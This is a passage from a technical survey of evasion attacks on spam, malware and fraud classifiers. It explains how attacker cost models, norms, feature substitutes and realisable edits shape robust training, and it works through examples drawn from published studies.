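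Comparing errors across the table's columns is not a fair comparison of the norms, because the same budget can allow much larger changes under one norm than another, and the gap grows with the number of features. With two features, an l∞ budget of 1 allows the change (1, 1), which has an l2 length of 1.41 and an l1 length of 2. With 10,000 features, the same budget allows a change with an l2 length of 100 and an l1 length of 10,000.

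One way to make the attacks comparable is to choose budgets that lower the ordinary classifier's score by the same amount. For w = (3, 1), budgets of 1 under l1, 0.95 under l2 and 0.75 under l∞ all lower the score w·x by 3. The best achievable errors are then 13.2%, 13.4% and 12.9%, so the l∞ attack, previously the most harmful, is now the least. The best weights against it become (9, 1) instead of (1, 0). The second feature got zero weight earlier only because a budget of 1 was just enough to erase its mean difference.

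The best weights also depend on which inputs the attacker can modify. If an attacker could also push benign inputs towards the malicious side, with the same budget, the difference between the mean scores would fall by 2B‖w‖\*. The best weights would then be those for a one-sided attack with twice the budget, which under l1 are (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). The threshold would stay halfway between the original mean scores, as in the earlier one-feature example. A defender who wrongly assumes that benign inputs move can therefore get the weights wrong as well as the threshold. Under l2, the direction of the weights in this example is the same whether or not benign inputs move.

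### Attackers who have to search

Under the weighted l1 cost of Lowd and Meek, the attacker does best by changing the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |wᵢ|/aᵢ. If removing the product's name lowers the score by 5 at a cost of 10, and adding a harmless word lowers it by 1 at a cost of 0.5, adding the word lowers the score four times as much per unit of cost. The dual norm is the largest of these ratios. If a feature costs nothing to change, the dual norm is infinite unless the filter gives that feature zero weight.

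An attacker who cannot see the weights can estimate them from the filter's verdicts. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the accepted one. The change that flips the verdict identifies a feature with a non-zero weight. The attacker uses this feature to construct a message right next to the boundary, then measures how far each other feature has to move to change the verdict. A feature that has to move a long way has a small weight.

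This method needs features that vary continuously. With yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a particular one can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek avoid the problem by not estimating the weights. Their attacker starts from an accepted message and tries to make it more like the ideal instance, either by undoing a change or by replacing two changes with one. When neither step produces a message that the filter accepts, the current message's cost is within the factor of two that they proved. In 2005 they tested this on filters with more than 250,000 features, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and reported that attackers who experimented with a reduced list of words did almost as well.

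*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the analysis to classifiers with curved or angular boundaries. It requires only that either the malicious or the benign region be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The malicious region is convex if a detector flags only inputs that meet several linear conditions at once, and the benign region is convex if a detector accepts everything within some distance of normal behaviour.

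The choice of norm matters a great deal when the malicious region is convex. With D features, the set of all changes costing at most C under l1 has 2D corners, each of which changes just one feature. The attacker tests all the corners. If the detector flags every one, it must also flag everything between them because the region is convex, so evasion must cost more than C. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an evasion that costs C. Repeating the test with larger or smaller values of C narrows the range. With 100 features and a minimum cost known to lie between 1 and 100, six rounds of at most 200 queries each are enough to get within 10% of the minimum. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that uses fewer queries, on the order of L + √L · D, where L is the number of rounds.

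The corresponding l2 set is a ball, which has no corners. Nelson and colleagues prove that getting within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum l2 cost can take at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For 100 features this is about 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of two, and more than 10³⁷ to get within 10%.

The defender chooses how to model the attacker's costs, but that choice does not change the actual costs, so this is not a reason to prefer l2. The bound is also for the worst case. An attacker who only tests raising or lowering one feature at a time (2D directions for D features) can still get within a factor of about √D of the minimum l2 cost, which is a factor of ten for 100 features. If the benign region is convex, a randomised method by Nelson and colleagues works for l1, l2 and other convex costs. It needs on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic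 factors, which is polynomial but comes to ten billion for 100 features.

A linear filter divides the inputs into two convex regions, so the exponential bound does not apply. An attacker with an l2 cost can estimate the weights with Lowd and Meek's line searches and then move the input directly against them. All these algorithms assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, which is difficult in practice because a spammer has to write an actual email with those values.

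### Robustness as regularisation

Most training methods penalise large weights, a practice called regularisation. It usually serves to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data, but the penalty can also represent an attacker. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that regularisation and robustness are exactly equivalent for the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that tries to leave a margin between the classes.

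Let yᵢ be +1 for a malicious training example and −1 for a benign one, and let b be a constant added to the score. The SVM's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)). It is zero for an example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1, and rises steadily as the example moves towards the wrong side. Suppose an adversary can shift the examples by amounts δᵢ whose sizes add up to at most c. If no linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, minimising the worst possible total loss is the same as minimising

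Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖\*

Training against the adversary therefore amounts to adding a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. The penalty is on the largest absolute weight for an l1 adversary, the sum of the absolute weights for an l∞ adversary, and the l2 length of the weights for an l2 adversary. The l2 penalty is close to the one in a standard SVM.

The theorem lets the adversary move examples of both classes, so it does not directly apply to a one-sided model. In the proof, shifting an example raises the loss by at most the size of the shift times ‖w‖\*, so the total increase is at most c‖w‖\*. To reach that maximum, the adversary spends the entire budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. At least one such example always exists because the data are not separable, but it might be benign, and a one-sided adversary could not move it.

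If only malicious examples can move, the upper limit still holds, because taking options away from the adversary cannot increase the damage. The adversary can still reach the limit if at least one malicious example has a margin of 1 or less, even if the classifier labels it correctly. The equivalence fails if the classifier is so strict that every malicious example has a margin greater than 1. The adversary must then use part of its budget to bring an example back to the margin, so the penalty overstates the damage.

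The defender can train the SVM with the penalty c‖w‖\* and check whether any malicious training example has a margin below 1. If one does, the solution is also optimal against an adversary restricted to malicious examples, because the two objectives are identical near that solution and both are convex. Real collections of spam nearly always contain a few messages that look legitimate, so the condition will usually hold. With a shared budget, the one-sided model therefore generally leads to the same classifier as the two-sided one.

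The shared budget is harder to accept than the freedom to move both classes. It suits random noise, which is unlikely to disturb every example as badly as possible at once. Xu and colleagues chose it for this reason, arguing that earlier methods, which gave each example its own budget, were too conservative. But each spammer does have a separate budget, and if they all discover the same weakness in a filter, they will all exploit it in the same way. An evasion attack therefore looks much like the correlated disturbance that the theorem rules out.

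If every malicious example has its own budget B, the term B‖w‖\* appears inside each malicious example's hinge loss, and benign examples keep their ordinary loss. The dual norm still determines which kinds of weights are vulnerable, but a single penalty added to the total loss no longer represents the attack exactly. The defender can also move the threshold by changing b, which may add less loss than changing the weights.

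### Few features or many?

By this reasoning, a defender who expects attackers to change only a few features should avoid relying heavily on any one of them. Wang, Liu and Chawla (2014), in *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They argued that spammers alter few features so that the message still works as spam, and that l1 regularisation is the best defence. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2018) repeated the recommendation in a longer version, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning*. An l1 regulariser penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to zero. According to the duality argument, that is the defence against an l∞ attacker, who changes every feature slightly.

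The disagreement is over which classifier would have been harder to fool, not over the attack. UTS (2015), the Australian university where Liu worked, gave an example from the 2014 experiments in which one extra dot near the centre-left of a handwritten 7 made a standard SVM classify it as a 9.

An l1 regulariser gives some protection against sparse attacks. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which also limits the largest weight, so a classifier trained with it may well do better than one trained with no penalty. But the penalty is the same for the weights (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), even though an attacker who can make one unit of change lowers the first classifier's score by 5 and the second's by only 1. A penalty on the largest weight would favour the second classifier.

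Experiments with linear models mostly support the duality argument. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and calculated the smallest change to each of 100 test images that would fool each classifier. The l1- and l2-regularised linear models both had a test error of 1.5%, but the l1-regularised model was significantly easier to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, which concentrates large weights on a few pixels. They did not test a penalty on the largest weight, which the theory would recommend as a defence against l1 attacks.

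*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) comes closer to such a test. Its subject is Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear SVM, and its proposed replacement, Sec-SVM, limits how large each weight can become. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), a later study of such detectors, writes the training problem as

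minimise over w, b: ½ Σₖ wₖ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), with lₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ uₖ for every feature k

where C sets the importance of training errors, and lₖ and uₖ are the lowest and highest weights that the designer allows for feature k. If all the limits are −u and u, no single unit of change can lower the score by more than u, so the designer is directly limiting the dual norm for an l1 attacker. Limits proportional to the prices aₖ would do the same for Lowd and Meek's weighted cost.

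In the 2017 experiments, against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes to an app's features, while Sec-SVM's took fifteen changes to fall that far. The paper describes the improvement as about tenfold, although these figures give a ratio of 7.5. The gain is substantial, but fifteen changes may still be easy if a malware author can add unused permissions or code to an app without affecting what it does. The 2020 study repeats the explanation that evenly distributed weights force the attacker to change more features, which is what the l1 calculation predicts when every change counts equally.

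When costs are unequal, the best classifier can again be close to sparse. In the two-feature example, suppose a unit of change costs only 0.2 for the second feature and still costs 1 for the first. The best weights against an l1 budget of 1 are then (5, 1) instead of (2, 1). The ratio |wᵢ|/aᵢ is 5 for both features, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. If l1 regularisation happens to discard the low-cost features, it may do well against sparse attacks, but it selects features by how much they help classification, without accounting for the attacker's costs. Sparse filters are also vulnerable when an attacker can replace a word the filter uses with a synonym it doesn't use.

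Sparsity is better supported as a defence against l∞ attacks. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) found that sparsifying images of handwritten digits before classification helped protect a linear classifier against tiny changes spread over the whole image. Spammers can seldom make thousands of tiny changes to a message, so the l1 analysis is usually more relevant to spam and malware.

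Defending a classifier against attacks measured by one distance can also weaken it against attacks measured by others, even if the model is nonlinear. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened a model made of 1,000 small decision trees by repeatedly training it on images in which an attacker had altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels. Its test error fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.20%, and it became the hardest of their models to fool when distance was the number of altered pixels. Measured by l1, l2 or l∞, it was significantly easier to fool than before.

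## Substitutes and changes that break the attack

An l1, l2 or l∞ cost depends only on how far the features move, but an attacker needs the modified email to still sell something or the modified program to still run. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that, in malware, the size of a change can be very different from its effect on the attack. Inserting many no-op instructions is a large change under these norms but leaves the program's behaviour intact, while removing a single JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may stop the attack from working.

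A norm therefore sets the cost of the padding too high and the cost of removing the tag too low. If a cost is too high, the defender believes attackers can't make a change that is actually easy for them. If it is too low, the defender trains against attacks that nobody can carry out, and may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs without any benefit.

### Swapping one word for another

Spammers can write "cash" instead of "money", or misspell "clearance", and lose few readers. Li and Vorobeychik (2014) call this "feature cross-substitution". It also occurs outside text. Unix has several commands that display or copy a file, so a detector that recognises only one of them is easy to evade.

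Their cost function gives each feature i an equivalence class Fᵢ, which contains the feature itself and its acceptable substitutes. If x is the ideal instance and x' the modified one, the cost is

c(x, x') = Σᵢ min aᵢ|x'ⱼ − xᵢ|, with the minimum over all j in Fᵢ for which x'ⱼ ≠ xⱼ

where aᵢ is the price of feature i, as in Lowd and Meek's weighted l1 cost. If nothing in the class has changed, the term counts as zero. If every feature is alone in its class, the formula reduces to the weighted l1 cost.

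Suppose "money" and "cash" form a class, all prices are 1, and the ideal email contains "money" but not "cash".

| Change | l1 cost | Equivalence-class cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "money" with "cash" | 2 | 0 |
| Delete "money" | 1 | 1 |
| Add "cash" and keep "money" | 1 | 1 |

After the swap, the new value of "cash" and the old value of "money" are both 1, so the term for "money" is zero. The new value of "money" and the old value of "cash" are both 0, so the term for "cash" is also zero.

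The l1 cost misstates the harm each change does to the sales pitch and also ranks the changes in the wrong order. Replacing "money" with "cash" has twice the l1 cost of deleting "money", although the deletion does more harm. Weighting the words differently cannot correct the order, because the weighted cost of the swap is the weight of "money" plus the weight of "cash", which is never less than the weight of "money" alone.

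The formula gives odd results for larger classes. If the attacker removes one word from a class and adds another, every term for that class is zero, so replacing "money", "funds" and "savings" with "cash" has zero cost. Yet adding one word to a class with three absent members costs 3. A simpler cost avoids both problems. It counts the words from the class in the email before and after the attack and takes the difference. This gives the same three costs for the pair in the table, and a cost of 2 for replacing three words with one.

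Li and Vorobeychik simulated attackers on the Enron collection of company email, using a version of Lowd and Meek's search. The attackers' costs were much lower when substitution was free, and the gap grew with the size of the classes. In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik formed classes from words that differed by up to two, three or four letters, and the filters' test error rose as the classes grew. The effect is weaker with small classes. In the NeurIPS conference's published reviews of the 2014 paper, a referee noted that two-letter substitutions did little more damage than ordinary changes at the same budget. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the difference tends to be greatest at medium budgets, since a very small budget rules out effective attacks of either kind and a large one allows both.

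### Why the best number of features rises

Filter designers often discard features that add little accuracy, to avoid fitting chance patterns. Li and Vorobeychik tested how this practice affects a classifier when attackers respond to it. They ranked features by the difference between their frequencies in malicious and benign examples, kept the n highest, and trained four types of classifier: naive Bayes, a linear SVM, an SVM with a curved boundary, and a neural network. Simulated attackers then tried to evade each classifier, both under plain l1 costs and under equivalence-class costs.

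| Data | Training / test examples | Class balance | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 / 2,000 | equal | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam | 1,158 / 289 | five legitimate emails per spam email | 5 to 500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 / 119 | four advertisements per non-advertisement | 5 to 200 |

Without attackers, the error was usually lowest with a moderate number of features. Adding attackers tended to move that minimum to a larger number, whichever cost function they had. Where much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error.

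When a filter uses few features, the attacker has more substitutes that the filter ignores. In ordinary training data, "cash" may add nothing once the filter has "money", so the designer drops it. A spammer who then replaces "money" with "cash" removes evidence that the filter would have counted. If the filter had kept both words with similar weights, the swap would have achieved nothing. Keeping both words does not always help, however, because if spammers seldom wrote "cash" in the training data, the filter will give it a weight near zero and the swap will work as well as before.

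The evidence for the shift is uneven. One NeurIPS referee could not see it in most of the Enron plots and asked whether it existed. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the error curves were often flat near the minimum, and that they had marked the smallest number of features that reached it. They did not claim that the shift was universal, and named a case where evasion did not change the choice. A minimum on a flat curve is easy to move, so the mechanism is more convincing than any particular number of features. The mixed-integer training method from the same paper also supports it, since its solutions used more features as the attackers' query budget grew.

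Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They compared a standard set of several thousand features of Windows programs with 40 features chosen because attackers without the source code would find them hard to change. They measured robustness as the share of 200 detected malware samples that none of eight automated attacks could disguise. The robustness of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, rose from 81.0% with the large set to 98.5% with the small one. Its ability to rank malware above harmless programs fell only from 96.2% to 94.6%, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 50% is guessing.

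The two results are compatible because the effect of extra features depends on which features are added, not just how many. They help if they cover substitutes for features the classifier already uses, but hurt if they are new things that an attacker can easily alter.

### Training on merged features

If two words are interchangeable to a spammer, the filter can treat them as one. Li and Vorobeychik replaced each equivalence class of such words with a single feature, which records whether any word in the class occurs or, if the filter uses word counts, their total count. Swapping one word for another in the same class then leaves the filter's input unchanged.

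On the Enron data, this simple method often did significantly better than both versions of Brückner and Scheffer's game-based training that Li and Vorobeychik tested. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, although an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error there. Li and Vorobeychik say only that the method's performance depends on the data. One possible reason is that merging also destroys useful distinctions. "Loan" and "noun" differ by two letters, so a two-letter rule can put them in the same class, even though the difference is useful to a filter for a linguistics mailing list.

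Chains of substitutions make this worse. If "loan" can become "lean" and "lean" can become "learn", a strict equivalence class has to contain all three, even if no reader would take "learn" for "loan". *Robust Encodings* (2020) studies the same problem for typing errors. It groups words and their misspellings into clusters and gives each cluster one token, so the classifier cannot distinguish the members. One of its two methods merges all words connected by a chain, while the other builds clusters step by step and can stop before they become too broad.

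Malware detectors use the same idea. Tong and colleagues describe two malicious-PDF detectors that record which paths appear in a document's internal structure. The older one, SL2013, has 6,087 such features. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with the same or a similar meaning, and the version they studied has 961.

A detector can also learn which features to merge. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of two Windows functions, CreateFile and CreateFileEx, that an attacker can exchange. The exchange lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so their sum stays the same. Their system, ERDALT, adds a layer that learns weighted sums of the original features from examples of modified malware. This layer on its own raised a neural network's robustness from 82.0% to 91.0%, and its area under the curve from 91.6% to 94.3%. The layer can also drop fragile features, which probably accounts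 for some of the gain. Because the layer learns from examples, a substitution that appears in none of them may still work.

### Feature changes that no working program has

A detector never sees a program directly, only the features that a mapping φ extracts from it. An attacker has to edit the program z itself, and a realisable change is one that some working program can actually have. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on the edited program:

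- The attacker must have a way to make the edit. Some attackers can add code to a program but cannot safely remove any.
- The program must still do what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The edit must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

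Edits also have side effects. A call to a new function needs valid parameters and may need a library that the program did not already load, and both can change other features. If a program has features x and the attacker wants to change them by δ, the edited program has features x + δ + η, where η is the change from side effects. The attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and η can raise or lower the score.

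A small change in feature space may therefore not produce a working attack. The point x + δ may lie just across the boundary but correspond to no program that runs, and the nearest working program may still be classified as malicious. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful change to the features is necessary for a successful change to the program, but not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of feature values, which is roughly true of image pixels but seldom true of software.

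The necessary condition is the part that is useful to a defender, because it means that if no permitted change to the features evades the detector, no edited program does either. This holds only if the permitted changes include every feature change that real edits can produce, so leaving out one kind of edit is a more serious mistake than allowing a few impossible ones.

Feature distance can also overstate the effort that real edits take, because one edit may change many features. Pierazzi and colleagues tested the Android detector Drebin and Sec-SVM, its hardened version with evenly spread weights, on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Evading Sec-SVM again required more feature changes, but every detected malicious app that the researchers' software could process had a variant that evaded it. These variants differed little in size and complexity from those that evaded Drebin. The researchers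 concluded that measuring the attacker's effort by a norm had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

Substitutes and broken attacks both fit into one definition if the prices apply to edits:

c(x, x') = the lowest price of any edit T for which T(z) still works and φ(T(z)) = x'

If no such edit exists, the cost is infinite. A synonym then has a low cost and a change that disables the program has an infinite cost, regardless of their distances. Few defenders can list every possible edit, so most have to approximate this cost. Tong and colleagues look for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without losing the malicious function, and hold them fixed during training. This amounts to assigning an infinite cost to changing a few features and using a norm to measure the cost of changing the others.

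### Recent studies that enforce the constraints

*Phantomware* (2026) notes that some programs may have no working variant that evades a given detector, in which case no attack algorithm can succeed. A failed search does not prove that no such variant exists, since the number of variants found depends on the attack. *DeepTrust* (2025) presents an Android detector whose benchmark has separate tracks for attacks that change feature vectors directly and attacks that modify actual apps.

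Changes to tabular data can produce combinations of feature values that no real input could have. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature vector for a phishing detector in which 100% of a page's links are empty but 20% lead to other sites, and a yes-or-no feature has the value 0.5. A designer can usually state the permitted values of each feature, but relations between features are harder to list, so *CaFA* extracts them automatically from the data. It tolerates a few violations because real records contain errors.

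Such rules do not necessarily protect the classifier. An earlier study reported that at most 60.0% of attacks succeeded under one type of extracted rule, and concluded that the rules made models more robust. With a better search, Ben-Tov and colleagues reached a success rate of 87.6% under the same type of rule.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how an attack's success depends on when the rules for valid records are applied. In the loan data, for instance, the monthly instalment must follow from the amount, the interest rate and the term. They either discarded invalid records after an ordinary attack or enforced the rules at every step of the attack. In a further test, they also held constant the fields that an attacker cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records. The table gives the average number of valid records that changed a neural network's decision, with the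 same l∞ budget throughout.

| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules enforced during the attack | Rules enforced and uneditable fields fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Discarding invalid records after the attack made the loan model look almost unaffected. Its score for ranking bad loans above good ones was 0.306, compared with 0.308 without an attack. When the attack followed the validity rules from the start, the score was 0.105.

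Holding the uneditable fields constant nearly eliminated successful attacks on the IEEE-CIS data, where much of the useful information is in features that the attacker cannot change. On the loan data, the number of successful attacks rose. Restricting the available edits cannot help an attacker who searches perfectly, so the rise must come from the search wasting less effort on invalid records. These counts therefore measure the performance of one search method and not the minimum cost of evasion. Zeng and colleagues also say that their budget is a stress test and does not represent an attacker's actual costs. For a one-sided model, the defender would need separate counts for malicious and benign records.

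### Recomputing the cheapest evasion

A defender can check an existing linear filter for both kinds of error without retraining it, starting with the features that have the largest weights. For each one, the defender lists the substitutes that would leave the attack intact. Sources include a thesaurus, common misspellings and, preferably, attacks the filter has missed, which contain the substitutes attackers actually use. The defender also marks the features whose removal would ruin the attack.

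Replacing feature i with substitute j lowers the score by wᵢ − wⱼ. Suppose a filter flags emails with a score above 1, and a fake lottery email contains "money", "free" and "winner", each with a weight of 2. The spammer has a budget of 2 and can only delete or replace words.

| Assumption | Cheapest evasion | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain l1, each deletion costs 1 | delete all three words | 3 |
| "Cash" (weight 0) and "complimentary" (weight 0.5) are free substitutes | swap two words and delete "winner" | 1 |
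| The same, but the scam fails without "winner" | none | infinite |

Allowing for substitutes brings the cost of evasion within the spammer's budget, which it appears to exceed under the plain l1 cost. But if the lottery scam cannot work without "winner", the email still scores 2.5 after the two swaps and stays blocked. That result depends entirely on "winner" having no substitute, so the list's entry for "winner" needs the most careful examination.

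The defender repeats the calculation for every malicious training example that the filter catches, and compares the share that can evade within the budget before and after the correction. The defender should then take the features responsible for the largest increase and merge each with its substitutes. After retraining, the defender should measure false positives again on legitimate mail, in case one of the new classes has grouped "loan" with "noun".

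## Setting feature prices, budgets and penalties

The lottery email calculation assumed that the defender knew the price of each edit and the spammer's budget. In practice the defender has to estimate both, and also has to decide what the spammer is trying to achieve. One spammer may only want the email to be accepted, while another may spend more to make it look as innocent as possible.

### Paying for acceptance or for a lower score

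In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik model both spammers. Suppose a filter gives each email a score f and blocks it if the score is above 0. The first attacker starts from the ideal instance x and looks for the cheapest accepted version x':

minimise c(x, x'), subject to f(x') ≤ 0 and c(x, x') ≤ B

where B is the budget. If every accepted version costs more than B, the attacker gives up and sends x unchanged. The second attacker has no fixed budget, and chooses x' to

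minimise min{0, f(x')} + c(x, x')

The first term is zero for every blocked email, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering the score until the filter accepts the email. After that, each further reduction benefits the attacker, but is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds its cost.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, also test a third attacker, who seeks the lowest possible score within a budget.

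To compare the three, suppose that lowering the score by d costs d²/4 and that the budget is 1, so the attacker can lower the score by at most 2.

| Original score | Cheapest evasion: new score (cost) | Score traded against cost: new score (cost) | Lowest score within budget: new score (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (0.01) | −1.8 (1) | −1.8 (1) |
| 0.8 | 0 (0.16) | −1.2 (1) | −1.2 (1) |
| 1.6 | 0 (0.64) | 1.6 (0) | −0.4 (1) |
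| 2.4 | 2.4 (0) | 2.4 (0) | 2.4 (0) |

When an email starts close to the boundary, the first attacker makes only a tiny edit. The second lowers the score by 2 in any email it edits, because each small step up to that point gains more than it costs. At an original score of 1.6, the second attacker gives up because lowering the score to −0.4 would cost 1 and bring a benefit of only 0.4. The first attacker still gets this email accepted, at a cost of 0.64. At 2.4, acceptance costs too much for all three attackers.

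If the defender lowers the threshold by 0.3 before the attackers can react, the filter catches all the emails that the first attacker disguised and none of the second attacker's. Only the first kind of attacker produces the pile of scores just below the threshold that can reveal evasion. A spammer who can test emails freely has little reason to add a safety margin, but may well want one if testing is impossible or the filter is expected to change within a week.

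The kink at zero makes the second attacker's problem awkward to solve. Li and Vorobeychik replace min{0, f(x')} with f(x'), solve the easier problem, and keep the original email if the result would still be blocked. They prove that this shortcut finds the right answer whenever evasion is worthwhile. They also state that it leaves the email unchanged when evasion is not worth the cost, but the example is an exception. At a score of 1.6, the shortcut moves the email to −0.4, as the third attacker would, even though the cost exceeds the gain. A defender can correct this by checking that f(x') + c(x, x') is below zero. Without this check, the classifier trains against some attacks that a rational spammer would not make, which is a conservative error.

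The second model also depends on the units of the score. The 1/4 in the example is the penalty weight, and doubling it halves the distance the attacker moves. If the defender multiplies all the filter's weights and its threshold by ten, every verdict stays the same. But the attacker now gains ten times as much from each change, and so moves ten times as far. A penalty weight is therefore meaningful only for a particular scale of scores. A budget does not have this problem, and it is easier to check against evidence such as the price of a stolen card.

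### How fast the cost grows

The cost of a change can rise in proportion to its size or faster. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen mainly use an exponential cost:

c(x, x') = exp(λ · √(Σ(x'ᵢ − xᵢ)² + 1))

where λ sets how sensitive the attacker is to distance. As printed, the formula gives an unchanged email a cost of e^λ instead of zero. Subtracting that constant corrects this without altering which change is best. The next table compares the corrected formula, with λ = 1, to a linear cost of d and a squared cost of d². It gives the largest distance d that each budget allows.

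| Budget | Linear cost | Squared cost | Exponential cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 6.8 |

A linear cost suits changes that the attacker buys by the unit, such as followers for a fake account. With this cost, an attacker who trades score against cost changes a feature either to its limit or not at all. If one unit of change lowers the score by more than it costs, so does the next, and the attacker continues until the feature reaches its limit.

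Squared costs are plausible when changes do more damage as they accumulate, as when readers overlook the first few odd words in an email but not the twentieth. They also give very small changes a cost near zero. Changing one feature by 1 costs 1, and so does changing 100 features by 0.1 each. If all the features have equal weights, the second attack lowers the score ten times as much. A near-zero cost for small changes is reasonable for pixels but not for an account's payment card, which the fraudster either replaces or keeps.

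Under the exponential cost, an attacker with a thousand times the budget moves only eight times as far. The defender should have a specific reason to believe this, because using this cost comes close to assuming that attackers with large budgets cannot make large changes.

Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that their results on the Enron emails were similar under all three kinds of cost. But the test used yes-or-no features, for which the l1 and squared distances are equal, so it could hardly have shown a difference between linear and squared growth. A test with continuous features, such as word frequencies or sums of money, would be better.

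### Separate prices for raising and lowering a feature

A single growth curve still treats all features alike. The simplest way to price them separately, with different prices for the two directions, is

c(x, x') = Σⱼ [ pⱼ↑ · max(0, x'ⱼ − xⱼ) + pⱼ↓ · max(0, xⱼ − x'ⱼ) ]

where pⱼ↑ is the price of raising feature j by one unit and pⱼ↓ the price of lowering it. If the two prices are equal, this is the weighted l1 cost of Lowd and Meek.

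In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) set feature prices for a detector of spam links on Twitter. They considered how much money a change would cost, whether it would disable the attack, and whether it would make the spammer more conspicuous. They then rated the price of increasing and of decreasing each of 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high.

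| Feature | Price to lower | Price to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of domains per server hosting the final pages | high | negligible |
| Distance between the servers a link passes through | high | negligible |
| Number of countries a link passes through | medium | negligible |
| Number of redirections | low | negligible |
| Average number of server addresses per final page | low | high |
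| Tweets sent by the account | negligible | medium |
| Hashtags | negligible | low |

Spammers save money by putting many domains on the same few servers. To lower a feature that measures this sharing, they would have to rent more servers from hosts that tolerate malicious content, but they can raise it without new servers. Sending more tweets costs little money but can push an account into the most suspicious few per cent.

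For training, Chen and colleagues turned the price categories into limits on how far an attacker could change each feature. In one of their 19 settings, the limit was 12% of the feature's largest value if the price was negligible, 6% if low, 3% if medium, and zero if high. The classifier was a set of decision trees, which repeatedly split the data by comparing a feature with a threshold. For each split it considered, the training algorithm worked out which examples an attacker could push across the threshold within these limits, and estimated how well the split would do after the most harmful moves.

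The data contained 186,526 malicious tweets and 236,146 benign ones. The table compares some of the resulting classifiers. Attack cost is the average cost of the cheapest evasion. Each feature is scaled from 0 to 1, and the prices for the four categories are 1, 2, 4 and infinity.

| Changes allowed in training (negligible / low / medium / high price) | Accuracy | Benign tweets flagged | Attack cost |
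|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| 3% for every feature | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| 5% for every feature | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| 10% for every feature | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| 12% / 6% / 3% / 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| 9% / 6% / 3% / 3% | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| 32% / 16% / 8% / 0 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the 12% setting made evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training did. Training with prices gave a better compromise between protection and false alarms than training with one limit for every feature, but the uniform 5% and 10% limits made evasion more expensive than any of the 19 priced settings did. They conclude that prices give stronger protection, higher accuracy and fewer false alarms, which is true of the 9% setting compared with the uniform 3% limit. Some of the advantage of prices may come from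 the training algorithm, since the classifiers with uniform limits used an older one.

Precise prices may matter less than the overall size of the limits. The 9% setting treated high prices as medium, yet its attack cost was almost as high as the 12% setting's, and it flagged fewer benign tweets. Raising all the limits in proportion, up to 32%, cut the attack cost by two thirds and more than doubled the false alarms. A defender would do well to try several sizes of limit before spending weeks refining the categories.

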